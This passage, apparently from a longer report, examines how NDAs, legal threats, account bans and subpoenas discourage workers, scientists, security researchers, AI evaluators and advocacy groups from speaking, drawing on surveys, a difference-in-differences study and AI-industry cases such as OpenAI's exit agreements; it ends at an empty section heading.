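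Companies often combine secrecy and non-disparagement promises in one contract, so *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) uses "broad NDA" for any contract that stops workers from sharing information generally. It quotes a contract from the Weinstein Company, the film studio whose co-founder Harvey Weinstein was accused in 2017 of harassing employees for decades. The contract treated as confidential anything non-public about the "personal, social, or business activities" of the company and its executives, which covers harassment as well as film budgets. The paper also cites a survey in which 57 percent of American workers had signed an NDA and 88 percent of firms used them for at least some staff.

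### Clauses that a court would not enforce

Employees decide whether to speak based on the risk they perceive, and workers tend to believe that their contracts are enforceable even when they are not. Those who know that the law limits these contracts may still be unsure whether it protects their exact words. Even employees who are sure they would win a lawsuit may keep quiet to avoid paying for a defence, as the target of a SLAPP might.

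A company may be able to suppress criticism without suing. Sockin and colleagues quote an employment lawyer's advice that a "strong letter" reminding a worker of the agreement may be enough to get a bad online review removed. They also mention Pariss Athena, a Black woman who described on a podcast the racism she had experienced at a large technology company, then remembered that she had signed an NDA and asked the host to take the episode down.

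Workers often sign secrecy and non-disparagement agreements when they are hired, before they know of anything worth disclosing, so they have little reason to bargain over the terms. The people who would benefit from a warning take no part in the negotiation.

### Three states narrow the agreements

Companies that use NDAs differ in many ways from those that don't, so comparing them shows little about what the contracts suppress. Sockin and colleagues found that employees rated their employers more highly in industries where NDAs were more common. This may be because NDAs protect trade secrets and companies share the profits with staff, or because unhappy workers keep quiet. Pay is also higher in these industries.

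Changes in state law offered a better test. From January 2019, California barred employers from requiring staff, as a condition of employment or in return for a raise or bonus, to sign away the right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace. The law also covered agreements that workers had already signed. New Jersey followed in March 2019 with a narrower law on discrimination, harassment and retaliation, and Illinois in January 2020 with one on unlawful employment practices. Neither was retroactive. All three laws left trade secret protections in place.

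The economists measured speech with about 3.9 million reviews that current and former employees posted on Glassdoor, a website for job seekers, between January 2015 and June 2021. Each reviewer gives an employer one to five stars and lists its pros and cons. They took the share of workers covered by NDAs from a 2017 survey of 33,000 workers, in which it ranged from 41 percent in construction to 70 percent in professional, scientific and technical services.

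Their simplest comparison used difference-in-differences:

effect = (rating after − rating before, where the law changed) − (rating after − rating before, where it did not)

In industries with above-average NDA use, the estimated effect was −0.044 stars. As an illustration with invented averages, suppose the average rating rose from 3.600 to 3.606 in the three states and from 3.550 to 3.600 in other states. The changes are 0.006 and 0.050, so the difference is −0.044. A before-and-after comparison of the three states alone would show a slight improvement and miss the effect.

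The method assumes **parallel trends**, meaning that without the new laws, ratings in both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can look for support by checking whether the groups moved together before the laws took effect. Sockin and colleagues found that they mostly did, unlike the Wikipedia articles in Penney's study.

The states that passed these laws also brought in harassment training, limited forced arbitration and raised their minimum wages. Those changes could have made workers happier and hidden some of the new criticism. The NDA laws should matter most in industries where most workers had signed an NDA, so the economists measured how the gap between high-NDA and low-NDA industries changed in these states, then subtracted the change in that gap in other states. This "triple difference" requires only that, without the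 laws, the gap would have changed equally in both sets of states.

| Comparison | Estimated effect on average rating |
|---|---|
| High-NDA industries in the three states and elsewhere | −0.044 stars (1.2%) |
| High-NDA and low-NDA industries within the three states | −0.135 stars (3.8%) |
| Triple difference | −0.162 stars (4.7%) |

The last two figures involve some extrapolation. The triple-difference coefficient is −0.270 stars for going from no NDA coverage to full coverage, and the economists multiplied it by 0.6, roughly the average coverage. But no industry in the data had coverage below 41 percent, so their estimate assumes that the effect stays linear down to zero coverage. For the widest coverage gap they observed, between construction and professional services, the model implies a difference of only 0.08 stars.

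Because only three states changed their laws, the result could also be due to chance. The economists assigned the three starting dates to randomly chosen states 500 times, and 5 percent of these assignments produced an estimate below −0.270. This is weaker support than the conventional significance test gave. However, when they examined each state separately, they found clear declines in California and Illinois but not in New Jersey, which had the narrowest law.

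### More complaints or more to complain about

The content of the reviews is more persuasive than the average rating. The section on an employer's drawbacks grew by about 8 percent, while the section on its advantages did not grow. Mentions of harassment and similar conduct rose by 22 percent, or about four more reviews in every thousand. Among people who gave three stars or fewer, the share who hid their job title fell by about 23 percent. General unhappiness might lead people to write longer complaints, but it would not obviously make them more willing to identify themselves.

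Workers also seem to have complained more to the government, although this evidence is weaker. Sexual harassment charges filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by 26 percent overall. The 16 percent increase among women was not statistically significant, and their complaints were already rising the year before the laws, which casts doubt on the assumption of parallel trends. Workplace safety inspections prompted by complaints rose by an estimated 43 percent, but this was not significant either, and the pandemic had given workers new reasons to complain.

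Sockin and colleagues conclude that the laws made workers more willing to describe bad experiences and did not make those experiences more common. Reviewers could write about events from years earlier, and companies have less reason to tolerate misconduct they can no longer hide. News coverage accounted for 20 to 30 percent of the effects on ratings and on whether reviewers hid their job titles, so some workers may have responded to publicity about NDAs as much as to the legal change. Ratings in high-NDA industries had also dipped after the Weinstein revelations, before any of these laws, but the dip faded.

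Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026) published the final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that ratings fell by about 6 percent and mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent, according to *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from the Upjohn Institute, which employs Sojourner.

Two other studies support their interpretation. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that after states weakened NDAs, the press published more about affected companies, particularly about legal issues and social responsibility, and the articles became more negative. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that workplace safety and other conditions improved after such laws. If that is right, worse workplaces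 do not explain the worse reviews. Complaints may also fall again as companies fix their problems, so a study that began several years after a law might miss its effect on speech.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Piper wrote that people who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all the equity they had already earned in the company (quoted in Willison, 2024). She thought this was probably worth millions of dollars.

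Companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for silence, and someone who declines is no worse off than before. OpenAI's documents instead threatened to take away pay that people had already earned. A leaver had to weigh the freedom to speak against the possible loss of most of their savings, without knowing whether they would ever want to criticise the company. Piper later reported two cases in which leavers had seven days to sign, which left little time to find a lawyer.

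Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign. He had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. According to *OpenAI: Exodus*, a 2024 account by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, he gave up equity that made up 85 percent of his family's net worth, though he remained under an NDA. His refusal helped make the arrangement public. Most people could not be expected to make the same choice. Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders could not tell a contented former employee from one who had promised to say nothing. Mowshowitz noted that William Saunders, who had worked on controlling future AI systems and resigned in February, answered "no comment" when someone asked why.

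Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the day after Piper's first report. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his posts, in which he wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that the company had never taken any back. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, called it embarrassing and said he had not known about it. *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* also reports his statement that OpenAI had never used the provision. Piper then published company documents bearing Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading closely, but employees could reasonably have taken the threat seriously. It could also have worked without OpenAI ever carrying it out, because people who signed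 and stayed quiet gave the company no reason to cancel their equity.

Within days OpenAI told Vox that it was contacting former employees who had signed the standard agreement, releasing them from its non-disparagement terms and confirming that it would not cancel their equity. Bloomberg reported that the release covered one-directional agreements, in which only the employee had promised not to criticise. A commenter on Mowshowitz's follow-up post, *OpenAI: Fallout*, doubted that every former employee had received the message and pointed out that anyone still under the contract could not say so. The secrecy made OpenAI's promise hard for outsiders to check, though the comment is not evidence that anyone was left out.

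### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the regulator

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns except to the companies that might be failing to address them. They argued that whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

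The signatories asked companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, and to support open criticism as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Their most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. A company could fairly object that a worried employee should not decide alone whether a process has failed. The signatories partly met this objection by agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel, once one exists.

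Thirteen people signed the June letter, seven by name and six anonymously. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. Of the eight signatories who had left their companies, six gave their names, including Kokotajlo and Saunders. Of the five still employed, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name, and the other four, all current OpenAI employees, were anonymous. We would expect this pattern if people feared for their jobs, but 13 volunteers are too few to measure that fear. Saunders's move from "no comment" in February to signing in June is also consistent with the lifting of a contractual threat, but by then he had prominent co-signatories and the press was paying attention, which could also explain the change.

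In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before disclosing information to federal authorities and to waive their right to SEC whistleblower rewards. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding anyone who wants to report possible securities violations to the agency. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The allegation is more serious than the dispute over public criticism, because staff can give evidence to a regulator without revealing trade secrets to competitors.

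### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also had non-disparagement terms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had never tied them to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had begun removing the terms in June, people who had signed them were free to say so, and the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

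In October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in Britain, resigned over Google's military work and told the BBC that she was ignoring a contractual ban on ever criticising the company. Her colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar clauses, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which summarised a Washington Post investigation. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that many had signed as a condition of employment and that dozens joined an internal discussion about the clause.

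A Google executive told staff that the company does not apply its ban on criticism to former employees. A spokesperson said, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility," as quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google has removed the ban on criticism after employment from new contracts but not from existing ones. Employees want it removed from those too. One of them reasoned that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

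Google's assurance offers some protection, because suing after giving it would embarrass the company. But future managers might not honor it, and an oral or informal promise may be harder to rely on in court than a signed contract. If Google does not intend to use the clause, it would lose little by deleting it. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest regardless of the contract, but not every public criticism.

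### From company reviews to safety warnings

Given the review study's results, broad agreements probably suppress some safety-relevant speech at AI companies. Workers' Glassdoor reviews in the three states became more critical when the law weakened their contracts, even though the reviews are anonymous and the risk of being caught was already low. The study also covers industries much like AI, with NDA coverage of 65 percent in the information sector and 70 percent in professional and technical services.

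This does not mean that NDAs suppress 5 or 6 percent of safety warnings, because a change in the average rating does not even measure how many reviewers were silenced. Starting from an average of 3.48 stars, the rating would fall by 0.162 if previously silent people who gave one star came to write about 6.5 percent of all reviews, or about 11 percent if they gave two stars. It could also fall that much without any new reviewers, if existing ones stopped softening their opinions.

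The speech also differs, because the state laws freed workers to discuss unlawful conduct, whereas an AI company may make a dangerous decision that breaks no law. Engineers are easier to identify than Glassdoor reviewers or Wikipedia readers and have more to lose, but they may have a stronger reason to speak. The effect on them could therefore be stronger or weaker.

It would also be hard to repeat the study with AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, so a new state law would affect them at the same time and leave few similar companies for comparison. OpenAI released its former employees from non-disparagement agreements in May 2024, which provides a clear date, but Anthropic began changing its own agreements within weeks, and the publicity could have encouraged people at every company to speak.

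Google DeepMind may offer a better comparison, because some of its staff now have the lifetime clause and others do not. Researchers could compare how often people in each group criticise the company after they leave. New hires will have seen less of the company's work, so the study should compare people with similar jobs and lengths of service, which will not be possible for years. Google has said it will not apply the clause to anyone who has left, so the study would also test whether an assurance frees people to speak as much as a changed contract does.

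## How do scientists and outside researchers respond to threats?

Academics and independent testers seldom sign away the right to criticise the companies they study, but they depend on grants, universities and access to other people's products. Whoever controls these can withdraw them. Social scientists have asked several such groups how they reacted to threats or the fear of them.

### Scientists under political attack

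In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed an amendment to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Four of the grants paid for studies of sexual behaviour. The amendment failed by two votes. That October a congressional aide mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed every grant, defended them all and cancelled none.

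For *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner 2008), the sociologist Joanna Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers caught up in the dispute and then sent an online survey to all 162. Of these, 82 (51 percent) answered. Half said they had since removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of grant applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Some had changed the research itself, with 7 percent reframing studies to make them less sensitive and 17 percent dropping studies or deciding not to renew them. Four had changed careers, and one of these had left academic research altogether.

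All but eight respondents had applied to the NIH again. Most thought the agency had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only a third thought their own chances had suffered. Kempner attributes this difference to changes they had already made to their applications. Those changes also make the most obvious objective check unreliable, since a keyword search of the NIH's public database would find fewer grants on these subjects even if the research had continued under other names.

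About 10 percent felt proud when they learned they were on the list, and another 37 percent felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Some said the attack had made them more determined to finish and publicise their work. But these people also censored themselves, so a study that classed researchers as either defiant or silenced would misdescribe many of them.

Kempner counted a change only if the researcher blamed the controversy for it. But she relied on memories two or three years old and had no comparison group, and she accepts that she could not show causation. In the interviews she asked, "How did this controversy change the way that you did research?", which assumes that it did.

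The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free speech organisation, keeps a database of attempts to punish academics for what they say. For *Sanctioned Scholars* (2025), it invited 635 academics who had faced such attempts between 2020 and 2024 to take a survey, and 209 (33 percent) answered. One in five had lost a job, and 94 percent described the effect on them as negative. Thirty-five percent said they were now more likely to express similar views, 35 percent said less likely, and 29 percent said nothing had changed. The average effect is therefore close to zero, although 70 percent reported a change. Conservatives tended to say they were more likely to express similar views again and liberals less likely, though FIRE notes that this may partly reflect who stays in academia or chooses to respond.

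FIRE also asked whether the scholars would change anything they had said or done, and 72 percent said they would not. Since 35 percent were less likely to say something similar again, at least 7 percent must have been in both groups, and regret cannot explain their reluctance.

### Holding back without being singled out

In April 2025, three months into Donald Trump's second term as president, Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, surveyed 760 fellow political scientists at US universities. According to its report *Threats to democracy and academic freedom after Trump's second first 100 days* (2025), 61 percent were holding back in at least one of four ways. The most common was avoiding speaking publicly outside their academic work, for example on social media (55 percent), and the least common was avoiding research or publishing on certain topics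 (20 percent). The group's description of its method gives the number of respondents but not the number of people invited.

Bright Line Watch asked respondents what they were refraining from "due to the situation on my campus and/or the broader political environment" (*survey questions, Wave 25*). That wording covers both a professor who fears losing a job and one who thinks political posts have become pointless. A follow-up question helps distinguish them. Among those holding back, 64 percent cited harassment, 48 percent professional consequences and 26 percent legal sanctions. Three-quarters of the non-citizens who held back worried about their immigration status, but non-citizens made up only 2 percent of the sample, about 15 people, so the true figure could easily be much higher or lower.

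Bright Line Watch also tried to measure how events since 20 January 2025 had affected respondents' academic freedom. Respondents rated their freedom, then rated it again after reading, "Suppose you had not experienced the events that have taken place" since that date. The difference is each person's own estimate of the effect. For public speech outside academic work, 30 percent thought they would have had more freedom without those events, 3 percent less and 67 percent the same.

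Although 55 percent were holding back from public speech, only 30 percent thought that recent events had reduced their freedom. Some of the caution probably predated the new administration, and some people may have gone quiet while still rating their freedom highly. The 55 percent is not an estimate of the administration's effect. The counterfactual question comes closer, but respondents had to imagine what they would have thought three months earlier, without the news, and those who dislike the government may exaggerate the difference.

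Eric Welch and Timothy Johnson surveyed 280 scientists at 131 universities, chosen at random from a standing panel called SciOPS. They reported the results in *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, a 2026 article for The Conversation that Techdirt republished. They asked whether scientists had taken particular actions since January 2025 out of concern for their work or careers. According to SciOPS, 55 percent had edited keywords in research proposals. Almost half had reframed a research topic, 43 percent had warned students or collaborators to be careful in public, and more than a third had abandoned plans on at least one topic. The article gives no response rate. With 280 respondents, each figure has a margin of sampling error of about six percentage points either way.

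The share who edited keywords is close to Kempner's 51 percent. But twice as many had given up a topic as in her study, even though her respondents had been attacked by name and most of these scientists had not. This may be because the threat was carried out. No researcher in the 2003 dispute lost a grant, but just over half of the scientists in the 2026 article said their funding had fallen. Some may also have dropped topics simply because they no longer attracted money, as scientists do whenever funders change their priorities.

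### Legal threats to security researchers

Security researchers look for flaws in software and devices, often without the maker's permission, which makes them the closest parallel to people who test AI models from outside. For *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues emailed a survey to 1,369 people who had posted on security mailing lists. Only 110 (8 percent) gave usable answers.

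The researchers disguised the purpose of their main question. Respondents saw five reasons for deciding not to study a product, in random order, and rated each on a slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One reason was "concerns with legal challenges", and the others were practical, such as a lack of data or computing equipment. More than 38 percent agreed that legal concerns had led them not to study a product. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the others.

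When asked directly, 49 percent of respondents said they had feared legal action over their research. About half of those had abandoned or changed a project as a result, or roughly a quarter of the whole sample. Twenty-two percent said someone had threatened them with legal action, and two people had been sued. One respondent wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade", meaning that the vulnerability had stayed secret all that time.

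Of the 24 people who had received a threat, 13 agreed that legal concerns had put them off a target. By subtraction, so did about 29 of the 86 who had never been threatened, or a third. Threatened researchers were therefore more likely to have avoided a target, as one would expect from Penney's survey. But most of the researchers who had avoided a target had never been threatened, so a count of lawsuits and lawyers' letters would miss most of them. The answers are not fully consistent, because a quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had made them drop a target. Perhaps they routinely avoided risky products without feeling afraid.

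*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), a pilot survey by two journalists, one of them pseudonymous, had more encouraging results. They advertised an online form through their own sites and social media and received 112 replies, 90 from security researchers and 22 from journalists. Anyone could answer, so there is no response rate. Of those who had received a legal threat, 63 percent said they had never withdrawn or altered their work in response to one. Among researchers threatened by criminals, 85 percent had not retracted or changed their findings.

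The survey's headline figure of 69 percent for legal threats seems to count only the 86 respondents who had been threatened in some way. Among all respondents, 52 percent of the researchers and 55 percent of the journalists had received a legal threat, which comes to about 59 people, or 53 percent.

Forty-four percent of all respondents answered yes to the question, "Has the fear of threats ever affected your research or reporting?" Some had dropped a line of research, and others had published under an organisation's name. A researcher who had received legal demands and a subpoena told Doe and Whittaker, "I do not submit anything with my name on it now." This person might well be among the 63 percent who never retracted.

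### Predictions and past behaviour

| Survey | Who answered | Threat | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempner | 82 of 162 (51%) | Named in a political attack | 51% removed words; 17% dropped studies |
| FIRE | 209 of 635 (33%) | Calls for punishment | 35% less likely to speak similarly, 35% more |
| Bright Line Watch | 760; number invited not given | Political climate | 61% holding back in some way |
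| Welch and Johnson | 280; response rate not given | Federal policy | 55% edited keywords; over a third abandoned a topic |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | 110 of 1,369 (8%) | Legal action by companies | 38% avoided a target |
| Doe and Whittaker | 112 volunteers | Legal and criminal threats | 37% of those legally threatened retracted or changed work |

Penney's 2017 respondents expected a personal legal threat to deter them most, yet people who have received one often carry on. These findings are compatible because a hypothetical question and a question about retraction concern different decisions. Someone who has finished a project has already spent the effort, *e* in the decision rule, and has a finding to defend. Someone choosing a new project can switch to a company less likely to make legal threats and lose almost nothing. Retractions should therefore understate the effect of threats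 on research, and the larger effect should appear in the choice of topics.

Predictions about leaving a career seem especially unreliable, because many more people consider leaving than leave. Nearly two-thirds of the scientists in the 2026 SciOPS survey were considering another career option. In Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, 11 percent said that government restrictions were compelling them to look for work in another state, overseas or outside academia. Among Kempner's respondents, 5 percent had made such a move because of the controversy. The threats differed across these studies.

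Similar caution applies to FIRE's even split. Scholars who say after a bruising dispute that they are now more likely to speak may be expressing defiance, and may behave differently next time. To find out, researchers would have to return to the same people a few years later and compare their predictions with what they had since said in public.

### The people who do not answer

Fear that keeps people from speaking may also keep them from answering a survey about it. Three researchers told Kempner that they would not take part because someone might subpoena the data, while eight others were eager to help. She concluded that her figures could be too high or too low.

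About 42 of her 82 respondents had removed words from their applications, but another 80 people did not answer the survey. The true share would be 26 percent if none of those 80 had removed words and 75 percent if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but a 51 percent response rate leaves a wide range of possible values, and most of the other surveys had lower response rates.

Fear can lower survey response rates. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that surveys US government scientists, usually gets replies from 15 to 20 percent of them. In *We Surveyed Thousands of Federal Scientists*, UCS reports that only 6.9 percent replied in one year and suggests fear as one reason. But some recipients wrote to ask whether the survey was genuine and the link safe to click, so caution about fraudulent emails may also have contributed.

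### List experiments

People who do answer may still not admit to holding back. A list experiment lets them report it without confessing. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people who test AI models and divide them at random into two equal groups. The control group reads four harmless statements:

- I reviewed a paper this year.
- I attended a conference abroad.
- I changed jobs.
- I taught a class.

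One group reads four statements, and each person reports only how many are true for them. The other group reads the same four plus a fifth, "I held back a finding because I feared the consequences", and also reports only the number.

The control group averages 1.8 and the other group 2.2. Because chance decided who was in which group, the harmless statements should be true equally often in both. The difference must come from the fifth:

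share holding back = 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4, or about 40 percent

A person who answers "3" doesn't reveal which three statements are true. Only an answer of "5" reveals that the sensitive one is, so researchers choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of one person. If they also ask the control group the sensitive question directly and 25 percent say yes, compared with the list estimate of 40 percent, about 15 percent of people were concealing it.

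The method assumes that the fifth statement does not change how people count the other four, and that people include it in their total when it is true. A frightened respondent who suspects a trick may leave it out, which would make the estimate too low.

Privacy costs a great deal of precision, because every answer also includes the random variation in conferences, jobs and classes. Suppose the numbers that people give have a standard deviation of 1 in each group, a typical spread for a list of this length. The standard error of the difference is

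√(1/*n* + 1/*n*)

where *n* is the size of each group. With 100 people in each, this is 0.14, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 68 percent. With 1,000 in each, it runs from 31 to 49 percent. A direct question put to only 200 people would give a margin of about 7 points either way, if everyone told the truth. The list experiment would need about 3,300 people to match it.

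With the 110 respondents Gamero-Garrido and colleagues recruited, the margin of error would be about 37 points either way, so an estimate of 40 percent would barely be distinguishable from zero. Comparing two years or two companies is harder still, because both estimates add uncertainty. A list experiment could work in a general survey of academic scientists, but there may be too few people who test AI models independently to run one with them.

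### Testing AI models from outside

Outside evaluators often try to make an AI model misbehave, for instance by looking for prompts that get it to explain how to make a weapon. AI companies generally forbid this in their terms of service, because criminals would do the same, so evaluators may have to break a contract to do their job.

For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026), two computer scientists gathered accounts from dozens of security researchers in the United States and Britain, and from lawyers who had advised them. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* that participants mentioned contract law, including terms of service, far more often than any other legal risk, followed by computer-misuse, copyright and defamation law. Some researchers had abandoned projects. Others had kept the flaws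 they found secret, and one of them had turned down a stranger's large offer for a collection of these flaws. Park and Thomas did not try to estimate how common these responses are, and their participants' accounts cannot show it.

Pisaniello and colleagues also report that a lawyer's reply alone sometimes makes a company back down, which suggests that access to a lawyer may determine who keeps publishing. Participants warned that a university's lawyers work for the university and may not protect the researcher.

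**Account bans.** An AI company can also close an evaluator's account without going to court, and the evaluator then can't repeat the tests or check whether the company has fixed the problem. Under the decision rule, a ban may deter more than a lawsuit. Suppose a ban would waste $40,000 of work and the evaluator puts its chance at 25 percent, for an expected cost of $10,000. If a lawsuit would cost $500,000 but has only a 0.5 percent chance, its expected cost is $2,500.

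The main American computer-misuse law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), by Kumar, Penney and colleagues, examines how the law applies to attacks on AI systems. Courts disagreed at the time about whether someone who is allowed to use a system breaks the law by using it in a forbidden way. The same attack, such as copying a model by sending it thousands of queries, could therefore be legal in one part of the country and illegal in another. The paper predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrower reading of the law in *Van Buren v. United States*, which it did in 2021. The Court left open whether a limit found only in a contract or policy counts as a limit on access.

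The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to bring charges under the Act over good-faith security research. That policy does not stop companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. Participants in the 2026 study had similar concerns about protections that rest on informal decisions or nonbinding guidance.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Security researchers have a temporary exemption. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a new exemption for research on bias and other harmful output in generative AI, largely because it thought the obstacles to that research came from companies' control over their platforms and accounts. This suggests that contracts and account bans limit AI evaluators more than copyright law does.

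### Permission and safe harbours

Researchers can remove most of the legal risk by getting consent from the company they are studying, according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025). The paper adds that many academics either ignore the law or assume that their university's ethics board has dealt with it.

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tested how easily researchers can get consent. Two academics and two independent researchers asked 75 makers of consumer technology for permission to look for security flaws, each in one product. Fifteen companies agreed, five refused, and the rest ignored the request, stopped replying or insisted on a phone call, which the protocol did not allow. The academics received permission from 13 of 38 companies and the independent researchers from 2 of 37. Part of this gap arose because the academics sent letters to every company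 that did not answer their emails, while one of the independent researchers sent no letters.

Only two of the 15 companies gave permission without conditions. Four wanted editorial control over the published findings, and two required a non-disclosure agreement. An evaluator who accepts such terms removes the legal risk by giving the company a say over any warning. Recruiting people to send the requests was also hard, and two researchers withdrew because they feared retribution from companies.

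A **safe harbour** is permission given in advance to anyone who follows published rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI developers make two commitments as minimum protections for researchers. (Red teaming is deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows the company's rules for reporting flaws. The technical safe harbour protects the same researchers from having their accounts closed.

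A company gives up little by making the legal promise, because it can still judge a researcher's conduct afterwards and sue a criminal. The technical promise is harder to design, because a company watching someone extract instructions for a weapon cannot tell whether that person is a researcher or an attacker. If claiming to do research were enough to keep an account open, attackers would claim it. The proposed solution is to let universities or other independent bodies vouch for researchers in advance, or to offer a fair appeal after a suspension. Vetting by universities would mostly help academics, though, and companies already gave academics permission more often.

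How well these protections work also depends on who decides what counts as good faith. When the proposal appeared, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all offered some legal protection to security researchers, but Anthropic and Meta kept the right to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. A researcher who found something embarrassing would therefore have to trust the company to judge them fairly. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its client companies can adopt. Such promises remain voluntary, and in July 2026 Pisaniello and colleagues were still urging companies to consider pledging not to threaten good-faith researchers.

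A company's promise not to act against researchers binds only that company. An evaluator testing one chatbot may need protection from the firm that sells it, the firm that built its underlying model and the firm whose computers run it. A company also cannot promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. In a guide for security researchers, the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2024) warns that even people outside the United States can run into trouble if they appear to have broken broad US computer laws.

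## Do lawsuits, subpoenas and audits quiet advocacy groups?

Campaign groups depend on donors and on people who talk to them in confidence, and a legal demand can expose both. They rarely need an account with the AI companies they criticise, so a company usually cannot punish them by closing one. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company.

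### The subpoenas from OpenAI

The demands arose from a lawsuit by Elon Musk to stop a restructuring that would turn OpenAI into a more conventional for-profit company. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. In April 2025 OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing him of a campaign to damage it (OpenAI, 2025). On 12 August a federal judge let its harassment claims proceed (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI's Harassment Claim*, 2025). OpenAI therefore had a legitimate reason to look for evidence that Musk was coordinating attacks on it.

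Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time staff, had filed a brief in the case that supported some of Musk's arguments. It had also worked on SB 53, a California bill that required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and gave some protection to employees who speak up. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August, while legislators were still debating the bill, OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

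The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the nine demands in *OpenAI #15*. Six concerned Musk, his possible allies or attempts to buy OpenAI. In the other three, OpenAI asked for the name of everyone who had ever given Encode money, with amounts and dates; all of Encode's documents about OpenAI's governance; and all of its documents and communications about SB 53. Calvin said this last demand covered private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

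The Midas Project, a watchdog group in Oklahoma, has one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that a man came to Johnston's home on 19 August with two 15-page subpoenas. In them, OpenAI again asked for all funding sources and everything the group held on its governance. Johnston said he would have gladly answered a question about Musk, and that the group's public tax filing showed it had taken in less than $75,000 the year before.

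The other five groups were the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). OpenAI reportedly asked LASST for its communications about two other California bills, one of which might have blocked the restructuring. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

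### Reasons and objections

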